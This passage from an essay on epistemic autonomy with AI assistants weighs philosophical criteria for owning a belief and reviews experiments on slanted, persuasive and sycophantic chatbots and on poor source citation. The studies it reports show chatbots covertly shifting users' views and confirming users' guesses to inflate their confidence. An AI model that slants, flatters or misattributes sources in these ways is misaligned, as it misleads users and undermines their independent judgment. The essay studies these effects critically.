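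On this view, the fact that Dana could have asked another assistant isn't by itself a reason for doubt. It becomes one if the two assistants seem about equally good in other respects but lead similar people to opposite conclusions from the same studies. At least one of them must then be misleading its users, and Dana has no independent reason to think it is Ruth's. Vavova thinks Cohen was in roughly this position, since he thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy. He could have stopped worrying if he had known that Quine was a captivating teacher and his Oxford counterpart, A. J. Ayer, a dull one, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to be carried away. Dana could stop worrying, too, if she learned that the company behind Ruth's assistant also sells after-school sports programs, because she would then have an independent reason to suspect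 that assistant.

According to Vavova, White thinks the real trouble in such cases is disagreement between equally able people. If that were right, Dana's problem would be that Ruth disagrees with her. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, the lack of dissenters would be no comfort. The same goes for a town where everyone uses the same slanted assistant and nobody ever meets someone like Ruth.

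Someone may have reason to respond to an influence on her belief even when it doesn't require her to give the belief up. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls some such cases "gray cases". Dana could reasonably keep her belief for now but spend an evening asking Ruth's assistant for its best evidence.

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, asks instead whether the influence put the person at risk of violating her own standards of reasoning. A pilot who has worked out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii should lose confidence when she notices that her altitude puts her at risk of oxygen deprivation, which can impair judgment without warning. Similarly, if Oxford made its students too lenient toward local arguments by the students' own standards, then Cohen should have become less sure. But suppose Oxford and Harvard taught different standards,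 and the students at each applied them perfectly. Elga thinks a graduate who learned this would have no special reason to doubt his views, and could just say he was lucky to have gone to the right school.

Elga argues for this, though it sounds complacent, with the example of Jill. When she was a baby, her parents tossed a coin to decide whether to give her a treatment that makes arguments for God's existence seem stronger or one that makes them seem weaker. If nobody could reasonably stand by their judgments while believing that a coin toss determined how they make them, then no reasonable person could ever learn that this had happened to them. Yet Jill could surely learn it, for example by watching the video her parents made of the toss.

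These philosophers ask how confident a person should be once she knows about an influence. A criterion of autonomy must also apply to the many people who never find out. Someone who has never heard of Ruth's assistant may be rational to trust her own assistant, even if its slant determined what she believes.

### How robustness differs from sensitivity and safety

Epistemologists use two similar conditions, but these vary whether a belief is true, not where it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains both. In Robert Nozick's sense, a belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it were it false. (This is unrelated to sensitivity to sources, the next candidate criterion.) George can see his hands, and his belief that he has them is sensitive because he wouldn't hold it if he had lost them. But if a demon were deceiving a handless George,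 he would still believe that no demon was deceiving him. Requiring sensitivity for knowledge therefore has the awkward result that George knows he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't the handless victim of a demon. Most epistemologists no longer think that knowledge requires sensitivity.

Ernest Sosa proposed safety as a replacement. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby possible situations in which the person holds it. George's belief that no demon is deceiving him is safe as long as no demons exist in any nearby possible situation.

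A safe belief may not be robust. Suppose it is a stable fact that teenagers sleep longer when school starts later. In every nearby situation in which Dana believes this, it is true, so her belief is safe. But a more dismissive assistant might have left her with no opinion. That possibility makes her belief less robust but no less safe, because safety depends only on the situations in which she holds the belief.

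A belief can also be robust without being safe. In Juan Comesaña's example, Judy gives every guest the same correct directions to a Halloween party, but the host will move the party if Judy sees a man named Michael. One guest very nearly comes dressed as Michael. If he had, Judy would have given him the same directions and he would have believed them, but they would have been wrong. He would believe the same thing if Judy's manner or opinions were different, but the host's plan makes his belief unsafe.

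Robustness is easier to apply than sensitivity or safety to the value part of Dana's belief, her judgment that sleep matters more than free afternoons. To test that judgment for sensitivity, we would have to imagine it being false while everything about sleep and afternoons stayed the same, and it is hard to know what that would involve. Safety has less trouble here because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* notes, it also applies to truths that could not have been otherwise. But we still have to know whether a belief is true to check whether it is safe. To check robustness, we can find out whether Dana would have judged differently with another assistant without knowing which judgment is right.

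### The trouble with plain robustness

As it stands, though, the criterion favors the wrong people. A man who decided years ago that early starts build character, and who never listens to anyone about it, would believe the same thing whatever assistant he used, so his belief counts as fully robust.

The plain criterion also seems to rule out the beliefs of people who have done nothing wrong. A newcomer asks the town librarian when the river last flooded, and she looks it up and tells him 1937. If she had been a practical joker, she would have said 1947 and he would have believed her. Her sense of humor has no bearing on when the river flooded, so by the plain criterion his belief isn't autonomous. The same would be true of almost anyone who learns a fact from one good source.

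The dogmatist's belief wouldn't change with the assistant, but it wouldn't change with the evidence either. That suggests measuring both. Let P(s, e) be the probability that a person comes to believe a claim after using an assistant with slant s when the evidence is e. Then:

- Slant gap = P(for, e) − P(against, e). This switches the assistant's slant while the evidence stays the same.
- Evidence gap = P(s, favorable) − P(s, unfavorable). This switches the evidence while the slant stays the same.

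An autonomously held belief should have a small slant gap and a large evidence gap. How large the evidence gap should be depends on the strength of the evidence, since one weak study shouldn't change anyone's mind by much.

"The evidence" has to mean everything available to the assistant. If it meant only what the user saw, an assistant could hide half the studies and still count as having no slant. It also seems right to compare only assistants that don't state falsehoods. The newcomer then passes, because any honest librarian would have told him 1937. Dana may still fail, because two honest assistants can choose different true things to tell her.

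The following table uses invented numbers to show the probability that each of three people will come to believe that a later start raises grades, when most of the large studies found a gain (favorable evidence) and when most found none (unfavorable evidence). The gaps in the last two columns are averages.

| | Favorable, AI slanted for | Favorable, AI slanted against | Unfavorable, AI slanted for | Unfavorable, AI slanted against | Slant gap | Evidence gap |
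|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogmatist | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Pure deferrer | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Careful user | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

The dogmatist has the smallest slant gap, but his evidence gap shows that he isn't responding to anything. The pure deferrer adopts whatever the assistant recommends, so his belief depends more than three times as much on the assistant's slant as on the studies. The careful user asks what the largest studies found and whether any found the opposite. The studies mostly determine what she believes, though a persuasive summary can still sway her.

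The deferrer's numbers depend as much on his assistant as on him. Developers could make both assistants follow the studies closely, for instance through consistency training, which rewards a model for giving the same answer however someone words the question. His slant gap might then fall to 0.05 and his evidence gap rise to 0.80, and he would do better than the careful user without having thought any harder. We could expose his dependence by including much worse assistants in the comparison, but if we include bad enough sources, the chemistry student who trusts her textbook will fail too. A reasonable compromise is to include the assistants a person might realistically have used, though people could still disagree about which those are.

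The brainwashed Beth has an evidence gap of about zero, since she would believe the same thing about Cicero's scribe whatever the history books said. Ann's evidence gap is large because she got her belief from one of those books. The criterion therefore separates Beth from Ann, but it can't explain what is wrong with Truetemp, because the thermometer in his head has no slant and his beliefs follow the temperature almost perfectly. So the two gaps are at most part of what makes a belief autonomous.

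### Experiments that switch the slant

Researchers can estimate a slant gap by randomly assigning people to differently slanted assistants. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) did this with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. Each participant talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. The researchers slanted the model with hidden instructions and didn't tell participants until afterward that it might be biased.

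In the first task, people rated obscure policies on a seven-point scale before and after learning about them. Conservatives tend to support two of these policies, including covenant marriage, which is harder to leave than ordinary marriage. Democrats moved toward these two policies when they used the conservative version and away from them when they used the liberal version. Based on the researchers' coefficients, the odds of a shift in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative version as with the neutral one, and about six times as high as with the liberal one. With the liberal version, the odds were less than half those with the neutral version. Republicans also moved away from these policies when they used the liberal version, but the conservative version had no clear effect on them, perhaps because they already agreed with it.

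On the policies that liberals tend to support, the conservative version reduced support in both parties, but the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, which also moved both parties in a liberal direction. If the researchers had compared only the liberal and neutral versions, they might have concluded that slant didn't matter on these topics. It is therefore safer to define the slant gap as a difference between two opposed slants.

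In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model, and settled on a final allocation. Democrats who used the conservative version of the model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The typical participant exchanged only about five messages with the model.

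These results don't give a pure slant gap, because the slanted versions could bring up different facts as well as different opinions. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They had 336 Americans discuss defense spending with a chatbot that favored cuts, one that favored an increase, or a neutral one. All three were supposed to give the same accurate budget facts. The two slanted bots both appealed to fiscal responsibility, one by stressing deficits and the other by warning against excessive cuts. On an eight-point scale, where higher numbers meant more spending, people who talked with the bot favoring cuts moved down by 0.44 points on average, and those who talked with the one favoring an increase moved up by 0.18. The neutral bot's users also moved down, by 0.25 points, and the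 difference between the two drops could have been due to chance.

The separation of facts and framing was still imperfect. The instructions that Wise and colleagues reproduce contain no fixed list of facts, so the model had some freedom in choosing them. The instructions also told the slanted bots to convince the user, so the result estimates the combined effect of framing and deliberate persuasion. And 178 of the 514 people recruited dropped out or didn't complete the minimum six exchanges.

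Nobody can observe one person's slant gap, because she can't have her first conversation about a topic twice. But a difference between groups sets a minimum on how many people the slant affected. Wise and colleagues report that 47 of the 115 people who talked with the bot favoring an increase (41%) raised their preferred level of spending, as did 20 of the 99 who talked with the bot favoring cuts (20%). A difference that large implies that at least 21% of such people would raise it after talking with the first bot but not the second. With samples this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 9 to 33 points.

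The actual share of people affected could be larger, because people who move toward a slant and people who move away from it cancel out in an average. Wise and colleagues think they saw some people move away. Of the 35 conservatives who talked with the bot favoring cuts, 12 moved toward more spending, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked with the neutral bot, and a difference of three people is weak evidence. Liberals who talked with the bot favoring an increase were more than three times as likely to move toward its position as away from it. Fisher and colleagues also found that people moved toward slants opposed to their own politics.

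Knowing about the slant seems to offer little protection. Warnings did not help in the research on slanted autocomplete by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Fisher and colleagues instead asked participants afterward whether the model had been biased. Of those who used a slanted version, 54% correctly said it was, and the slant seems to have influenced them about as much as it influenced the rest. By Vavova's principle, the people who noticed the bias should have lowered their confidence, because they had an independent reason to do so. However, the sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and whether people noticed the bias may have depended on how much their opinions had changed.

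People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected, but this was clear only for Democrats on the conservative policies. Fisher and colleagues recommend AI education partly on this basis. That seems premature, because the study did not randomly assign knowledge of AI, and people who consider themselves knowledgeable may differ from others in many other ways.

Neither experiment varied the evidence, so neither measured an evidence gap. Measuring one would take at least four groups, as in the invented table, with some participants using an assistant that draws on strong studies and others using one with the same slant that draws on weak studies. Without those groups, a participant whose belief barely changed could be either a careful user or a dogmatist.

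### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Anyone running such an experiment must first decide which differences between assistants count as slant and which as evidence. Vavova points out that whether a fact is relevant depends on the belief. Coming from San Francisco is irrelevant to whether a woman's views on gay rights are true, but it is relevant to someone else's belief about where she was born.

For the claim about grades, researchers can ask whether a feature of an answer would be just as likely to appear if the claim were false. A pleasant typeface would be just as likely, but the phrase "strong evidence" is harder to classify. A reader should respond to the phrase if the assistant uses it only when the evidence is strong, but not if the assistant uses it in nearly every answer. Researchers can find out which the assistant does by checking a few hundred answers against the studies behind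 them.

Differences that bear on the value part are much harder to classify. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques that the three versions used in the budget conversations. But the conservative version emphasized citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasized a more equitable society and the needs of vulnerable residents. A mayor should presumably think about all of these, so hearing more about veterans from one version than from the other could count as exposure to a bias or to a reason.

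The political philosopher Brian Barry put a similar case to Cohen. Two people see the same play and agree about its strengths and weaknesses, but one likes it more because they weigh those differently. Barry doesn't think either is irrational. Cohen answers that they can comfortably go on disagreeing if each thinks his own judgment is better, but that it would be odd to do so if they attributed the difference only to their backgrounds. Dana and Ruth could agree on every fact about sleep, sports and buses and still be in this position if their assistants, rather than their backgrounds, led them to weigh those facts differently.

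Elga would be less troubled by their case, as long as each reasons well by her own standards. But his argument is about rational confidence, and the case he finds least troubling may be the most troubling for autonomy. Suppose that months of conversation have taught Dana to care more about sleep in everything from her son's bedtime to her own working hours. Her judgment about the school now fits her standards perfectly, and she may be reasonable to keep it. Yet with Ruth's assistant she would have had different standards, and she never chose between the two sets.

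If developers alone decide what counts as irrelevant, they can define away a slant. For example, an assistant that never mentions teenagers' jobs would have no slant on that topic if its developers considered jobs irrelevant. It would be fairer to ask people on each side what they think matters, include all of it in both versions, and vary only the order and wording. Ruth and Dana could then agree that any remaining gap was not due to a reason. Dana could also help decide what counts as irrelevant by saying, once she was informed, which differences she would have wanted to affect her, though that brings back the problems with informed endorsement. The assistant's own recommendation is a borderline case. It may be useful evidence about grades, since the assistant has covered more studies than Dana ever will, but it probably adds nothing to what she already knows about how much an afternoon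 is worth to a family.

The evidence gap can be adapted to values more easily, because judgments about what matters should still respond to facts. If half the students at Dana's school worked after class, a later start would burden families far more than if one in twenty did. Someone who would reach the same conclusion with the same confidence either way is probably not giving those jobs any weight, whichever assistant she asked.

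## Sensitivity to sources: does the believer track where the claim came from?

Dana can't go back to September and start again with Ruth's assistant to test how robust her belief is, but she can keep track of where its supporting claims came from and how much each source deserves her trust. Under the criterion of sensitivity to sources, a belief is her own to the extent that her confidence in it rises and falls with the reliability and independence of its sources.

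Sensitivity to sources explains what is wrong with Truetemp's temperature beliefs, which robustness could not. He doesn't know about his implanted thermometer, so if it broke, he would believe its readings just as firmly.

### Monitoring the speaker

Fricker holds that a hearer should assess a speaker's trustworthiness throughout their exchange. The hearer meets this requirement if she would notice and respond to any signs of untrustworthiness. She need not investigate everyone as an intelligence service would. Much of this monitoring may happen without her awareness, and she may be able to say only that she didn't like the look of someone.

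Fricker divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence. Because few people lie well, a hearer may presume that a speaker is sincere as long as she stays alert for signs of insincerity. She may presume competence only on everyday matters, such as the speaker's own name or what he had for breakfast. On subjects that people often get wrong, she needs specific knowledge of his abilities and circumstances. The effect of school hours on grades is one of these subjects.

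People seem to have some natural sensitivity to sources. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans evolved mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, and that vigilance rules out only blind trust. Pedestrians on a crowded street, for example, trust one another not to collide partly because they are all watching where others are going. In conversation, people watch for competence and benevolence, which vary with the topic and the occasion. A dealer may know a great deal about Japanese prints but be a poor guide to one she is selling. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before. But careful judgments take effort, so adults often rely on general impressions, and they can form an impression of someone's trustworthiness after seeing a photograph for a tenth of a second.

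People can't judge an assistant by its face or tone of voice. Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik (2025), in *Talking and Thinking with AI*, note that many of the usual cues are already missing or easy to fake online, and that a chatbot also leaves out the debates and methods behind a claim. Fricker thinks the best way to judge a speaker is to work out why she said what she did, and the second best is to extrapolate from her past accuracy. Dana can easily guess why an exhausted parent might exaggerate, but she has much less idea why her assistant wrote "strong evidence" rather than "some evidence", so she has to depend more on its past accuracy.

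### A novice among experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about something she can't judge herself. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. She usually can't check the arguments directly, because only a specialist could tell whether many of their premises are true. But she can watch the experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other can't, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are less reliable signs, since a well-coached witness can have both.

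Suppose Dana stages a debate between her assistant and Ruth's. Each can rebut almost anything within seconds, and could probably do the same if it had to switch sides, so winning is weaker evidence of being right than it would be in a debate between two professors. Neither assistant has a school bus driver's stake in the question, but both companies want their users to come back, which gives them some reason to please her. Dana can also build up a track record from statements she can check later, such as the date of a school board meeting, but getting a date right is weak evidence that the assistant can evaluate research on sleep.

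Agreement is easier to find, since Dana could ask three assistants or read twenty posts. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who counts how many people agree with the guru will find his opinion very well supported, but the followers' agreement adds no evidence for it. Likewise, four people who repeat a rumor they all heard from a fifth add no evidence that it is true.

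### One source that looks like three

The resulting error is easy to calculate. Suppose Dana starts with even odds on whether later school starts raise grades, and then reads a report that they do. Its source would report this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This is a likelihood ratio of 4. Her odds should become 4 to 1, or 80% confidence. If two more sources of the same quality independently report the same thing, she should multiply her odds by 4 twice more, which gives 64 to 1, or about 98.5%.

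If one model wrote all three reports by rewording a single answer, the second and third would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so Dana should stay at 80%. If she can't see their common origin and treats them as independent, she will expect to be wrong in about one of every 65 such cases, but she will be wrong in one of every five.

She may also suspect that the reports share a source without being sure. The table shows how confident she should be after three matching reports, assuming they are either fully independent or all repeat one source.

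| Chance that all three repeat one source | Odds in favor of the claim | Warranted confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10% | about 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 50% | about 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Even a 10% chance of copying cuts the odds that the claim is true by more than two-thirds. Three independent sources would all make the same mistake less than 1% of the time, but one source repeated three times would make it 20% of the time. So if the claim is false, the sources probably agree because of copying.

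Sources can also be partly independent. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies to Goldman that opinions which depend on one another can still add evidence. An editor who reprints wire stories, for example, adds some if she checks them first. If she would reprint 90% of true stories but only 45% of false ones, seeing a story in her paper should double a reader's odds that it is true, say from 4:1 to 8:1. A second source adds evidence only if it would have been less likely to repeat the claim if the claim were false. When Dana asks her assistant to restate its answer, she will almost certainly get another yes whether or not the answer is correct. Asking in a new conversation might expose a random slip, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Another company's assistant is a better check, though it may have relied on the same articles.

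Someone reading a page of search results may notice that five articles quote the same professor. A generated answer merges its sources into a single text, as Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) point out in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Unless the assistant shows where each claim came from, the reader can't tell whether the answer rests on six studies or one press release.

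Even people who can see a common origin may not look for it. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people notice dependence between sources when it is obvious, as it often is face to face, but overlook it when ideas spread through a population. Memory may add to the problem. Gutoreva and colleagues discuss source monitoring, which is how people remember and evaluate where information came from. If an article about sleep reported the researcher's study and the assistant summarized the article, Dana has only one reason for her belief, but by October she might remember the researcher's clip, the article and the assistant's answer as three separate reasons.

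Dana's neighbor made this mistake without AI, since his two sets of records shared one clerk's error, but his belief was still his own. Requiring a person's confidence to match the facts about her sources, including facts she couldn't have noticed, would therefore be too strict. A better version of the criterion requires that she would adjust her confidence in response to the signs available to her. The neighbor meets it, because he would have reconsidered if anyone had mentioned that the two offices shared their records.

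However, an alert user would meet this version by default if an assistant concealed where all its claims came from, because she would have no signs to respond to. So the criterion has to apply to the person and the system together. Dana must be disposed to respond to signs of a poor or repeated source, and the assistant must leave enough of those signs for her to find.

### When silence is evidence

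People also learn from what their sources don't report. Sanford Goldberg has examined the common thought that if something were true, one would have heard about it by now. This is a good reason for belief only if some source covers matters of that kind, has had time to find out, and is likely to report what it finds, and if the report is likely to reach the person.

Dana has never heard of a nearby district that tried a later school start and gave it up. Suppose she begins with even odds that one exists. If her local newspaper has an education reporter and she had a 90% chance of reading about such a reversal, hearing nothing should make her about 91% confident that there hasn't been one. If she relies on a feed that had only a 10% chance of showing her the story, hearing nothing should make her only about 53% confident.

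The absence of a story from Dana's feed is hard to interpret because she doesn't know which figure applies. Unlike a newspaper that covers the school board, the feed has no recognizable area of responsibility, and it may leave out a reversal three towns away because the story seems unlikely to hold her attention. Even after hours of scrolling, she has little reason to think she would have heard about the reversal.

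How much someone can infer from what an assistant leaves out depends on the question. Dana asked whether later school starts help students. A good answer could leave out the cost of buses, so the omission is no evidence that buses would be cheap. If she had asked what went wrong in districts that made the change, and a capable assistant had searched thoroughly and found few problems, she would have learned much more from what it didn't mention.

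### Evidence made to fit the user's guess

The independence problem arises when several reports come from one source. With a sycophantic assistant, that source may be the user's own guess. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a person who forms a hypothesis from initial evidence, tells a chatbot about it, and receives an example. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and draws its example from the world. As she sees more examples, she will come to favor whichever of the hypotheses she is considering best fits reality. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example as if her hypothesis were true.

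Let h be any hypothesis, d₀ the initial evidence, d₁ the new example and h* the hypothesis the person states. She updates by Bayes' rule, so p(h | d₀, d₁) is proportional to p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀). This is correct if the example came from the world, but the chatbot drew it from p(d₁ | h*). Batista and Griffiths assume that people state h* with probability p(h* | d₀), so people are twice as likely to state a hypothesis they find twice as plausible. Averaged over all the hypotheses people might state and all the examples they might receive, confidence in each hypothesis after the conversation is exactly p(h | d₀), the same as before.

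People can each become more confident even though their average confidence stays the same. Suppose a hundred people think hypotheses A and B are equally likely. Fifty happen to suggest A to the chatbot and fifty suggest B, and it gives each person an example chosen as if their hypothesis were true. Examples of type X occur 80% of the time if A is true and 20% if B is, and all other examples are of type Y. Of the fifty who suggested A, forty see an X and become 80% confident in A, while ten see a Y and drop to 20%, so their average confidence in A is now 68%. Likewise, the fifty who suggested B are now 68% confident in B on average. Across all hundred people, average confidence in A is still 50%, whichever hypothesis is true. If the chatbot keeps choosing examples to fit what each person first suggested, both groups will approach certainty, including the group whose hypothesis is false.

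The only mistake in this model is about where the examples came from; nobody is biased or otherwise reasons badly. Someone who knew that the chatbot chose examples to fit her guess would ignore them, because she would see the same kind of example whatever the truth was. Sensitivity to sources would therefore protect her completely, while reasoning more carefully about the examples would not help.

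Batista and Griffiths tested the model with 557 people recruited online, using a variant of a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. After each of the first two rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

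The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the chatbot. One chose sequences that fit both the rule and the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had guessed "increases by 2". Another chose sequences that fit the rule but contradicted the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third used a fixed list of random even numbers. A fourth had instructions to validate the participant enthusiastically, and the last had no special instructions about choosing sequences.

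Of the participants who saw random sequences, 29.5% discovered the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the uninstructed chatbot. The rates were 11.8% with the enthusiastic version, 8.4% with confirming sequences and 14.1% with disconfirming ones. Average confidence rose by 5.4 points with the uninstructed chatbot and 9.5 with confirming sequences, but fell by 20.6 with disconfirming sequences and 56.8 with random ones. Participants who saw confirming sequences and never found the rule still became 10.5 points more confident.

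The comparison between the uninstructed chatbot and random sequences is the most convincing result because the difference is so large. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and disconfirming sequences could have been due to chance. Batista and Griffiths also report that the uninstructed and confirming chatbots had statistically equivalent discovery rates, but they counted any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, and both rates were below 11.9%. People who saw random sequences were the most likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16%, against 2% with confirming sequences), which may have affected the averages.

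The puzzle also differs from questions about politics or medicine in that nobody had a stake in it, and the median participant finished the whole study in under six minutes. People may hold firmer views about their children's school, which could make their confidence harder to inflate, or assistants may be more reluctant to contradict them. But the experiment does show that a chatbot can mislead without saying anything false, since every sequence in the confirming version fit the rule.

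The way Dana words her questions could have a similar effect. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky, who found that people often choose search terms that reflect what they already suspect, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and don't recognize these as biased. If Dana asks for the benefits of a later start, she may get five real benefits. That list would show that benefits exist, but it would be little evidence that they outweigh the costs.

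### Do users notice a faulty assistant?

One way to test whether people meet Fricker's requirement is to make a source unreliable and see whether they respond. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

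In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. On each puzzle, the researchers' hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

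The difference between these two rates, about 13 percentage points, is a rough measure of sensitivity. It would be close to 100 for someone who always recognized a wrong answer and zero for someone who never did. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those who could use it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and only 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Yet access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who happened to get more faulty answers were not clearly less confident.

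Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. The name may be a little harsh, since people who had seen chatbots solve similar puzzles had some reason to expect a correct answer, and they didn't know that the researchers had tampered with this one. But they could have caught the errors with a minute's arithmetic. Dana would have no such easy way to catch a false claim about the research on grades.

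People can do better when they have a reason to check. In a third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty answers they received, compared with 20.0% for people without payment or feedback. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they were more discriminating, not just more suspicious. The gap between how often people followed correct answers and how often they followed faulty ones was about 35 percentage points with payment and feedback, compared with about 8 without. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects. The feedback may be hard to reproduce in ordinary life, where nobody immediately tells Dana whether her assistant was right about sleep.

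### Do users open the sources?

Many assistants now cite web pages, which should make it easier to check where a claim came from, but few people seem to open them. The Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits where a summary appeared. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because they may appear mostly for simple questions, where skipping the source is often sensible.

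The citations have often been poor. In early 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Later that year, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. Models have improved a great deal since, so these rates are probably out of date.

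Even with better models, Dana learns little from a link, or from the phrase "strong evidence", if the assistant attaches either to nearly every answer. She would have to open the link and check whether the page supports the claim. A user who is reassured by links she never opens is responding to a feature of her source that has little to do with its reliability.

### Whether this asks too much of laypeople

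This evidence might suggest that ordinary people can't meet the criterion. Some philosophers already doubt that novices can judge human experts well. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues against the hope that novices can reliably reach a better justified judgment by assessing the experts who disagree. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a layperson should do if every expert might be biased, or if she can't tell which ones are, and suspects that this is often our situation.

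But people don't have to solve such problems alone. Sperber and colleagues describe how institutions do much of the work of vigilance. Examiners certify doctors and accountants, courts question witnesses under strict rules, and journals have scientists review papers before publishing them. A patient who can't assess her surgeon's knowledge of anatomy can rely on the people who tested it. She is still sensitive to her source in an important way, because she would look for another surgeon if the medical board revoked this one's license.

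This reply shifts some of Guerrero's problem from experts to institutions, which laypeople then have to judge. Sperber and colleagues admit that certification can be inadequate or corrupt, and that some institutions protect a dogma instead of testing it. Still, there are far fewer institutions than experts, and their failures tend to become public, so it is realistic to expect laypeople to monitor a handful of them.

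Shared vigilance works less well for AI answers, because each person may get a different one. Suppose each reader of a newspaper article has a 1% chance of checking its main source. If five hundred people read it, the chance that at least one of them will check is over 99%, and that person can write to the editor. If Dana's assistant composes an answer for her alone, there is only a 1% chance that anyone will check it, because even her most careful neighbors will never see it.

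Institutions can instead audit an assistant by checking a large sample of its answers, as the broadcasters did. Gutoreva and colleagues also recommend requiring AI systems to give justifications, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources, which would give users more to respond to. Dana can learn from an audit how often an assistant misreports its sources in general, but not whether it did so in her case. The results are still useful if they reach her and she would act on them. For example, if she read that her assistant often overstates education research, she could open the study behind its claim about grades before sending her letter to the school board.

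## Understanding the reasons for oneself

Suppose Dana opens the study and finds that her assistant reported it accurately. She now has good grounds for trusting the claim about grades. But if her nephew asks why starting school later would improve grades, she may only be able to tell him that researchers found it does. On one demanding view, her belief is not yet fully her own. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, quotes Sanford Goldberg's description of an autonomous thinker as someone who judges on the basis of reasons she possesses, appreciates their significance, and could explain how they bear on the question.

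### What understanding consists of

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats understanding as a set of abilities. Let p be a claim and q the reason it is true. Someone understands why p if she believes p, believes that q is why, and can do the following in suitable circumstances:

1. Follow another person's explanation of why p.
2. Explain why p in her own words.
3. Conclude from q that p is true, or probably true.
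4. Draw the matching conclusion about a similar case from a similar reason.
5. Give q as the explanation when told that p.
6. Give the matching explanation when told about a similar case.

In Dana's case, p might be that a later start raises grades, and q that teenagers' body clocks run late, so an early start cuts their sleep short and they learn less. After reading her assistant's answer, she could probably follow this explanation and repeat it. Applying it to similar cases is a harder test, because she can't do that just by remembering the assistant's words. If the school board proposes a later start for seven-year-olds too, she should notice that the explanation may not apply to them, because their body clocks haven't shifted yet. If a swimming team gets faster after its coach cancels dawn practice, she should think of sleep as a possible reason.

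Hills also holds that a person can understand why something is so only if it is so. That condition doesn't belong in a criterion of autonomy. Dana's neighbor can't understand why a later start would cost nothing, because it would cost something, but he still reached his belief through his own careful thinking. He can explain his sums and redo them if someone adds a bus route. For autonomy, it seems enough to have the abilities for the reasons one actually relies on, even if those reasons are mistaken.

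### Moral questions and train times

When a station clerk tells Dana that her train leaves at 6:10, she doesn't need to know why it leaves then. Suppose she then asks a friend whether it is wrong to eat meat, the friend says yes without giving a reason, and Dana believes it. Hills calls a moral claim without supporting reasons "pure moral testimony", and many philosophers find it odd to rely on. They don't object if Dana takes her friend's word on whether animals suffer, or if she listens to her friend's moral advice and assesses it. The puzzle is why Dana shouldn't also take her friend's word on the moral claim, if the friend is right and Dana could gain knowledge that way.

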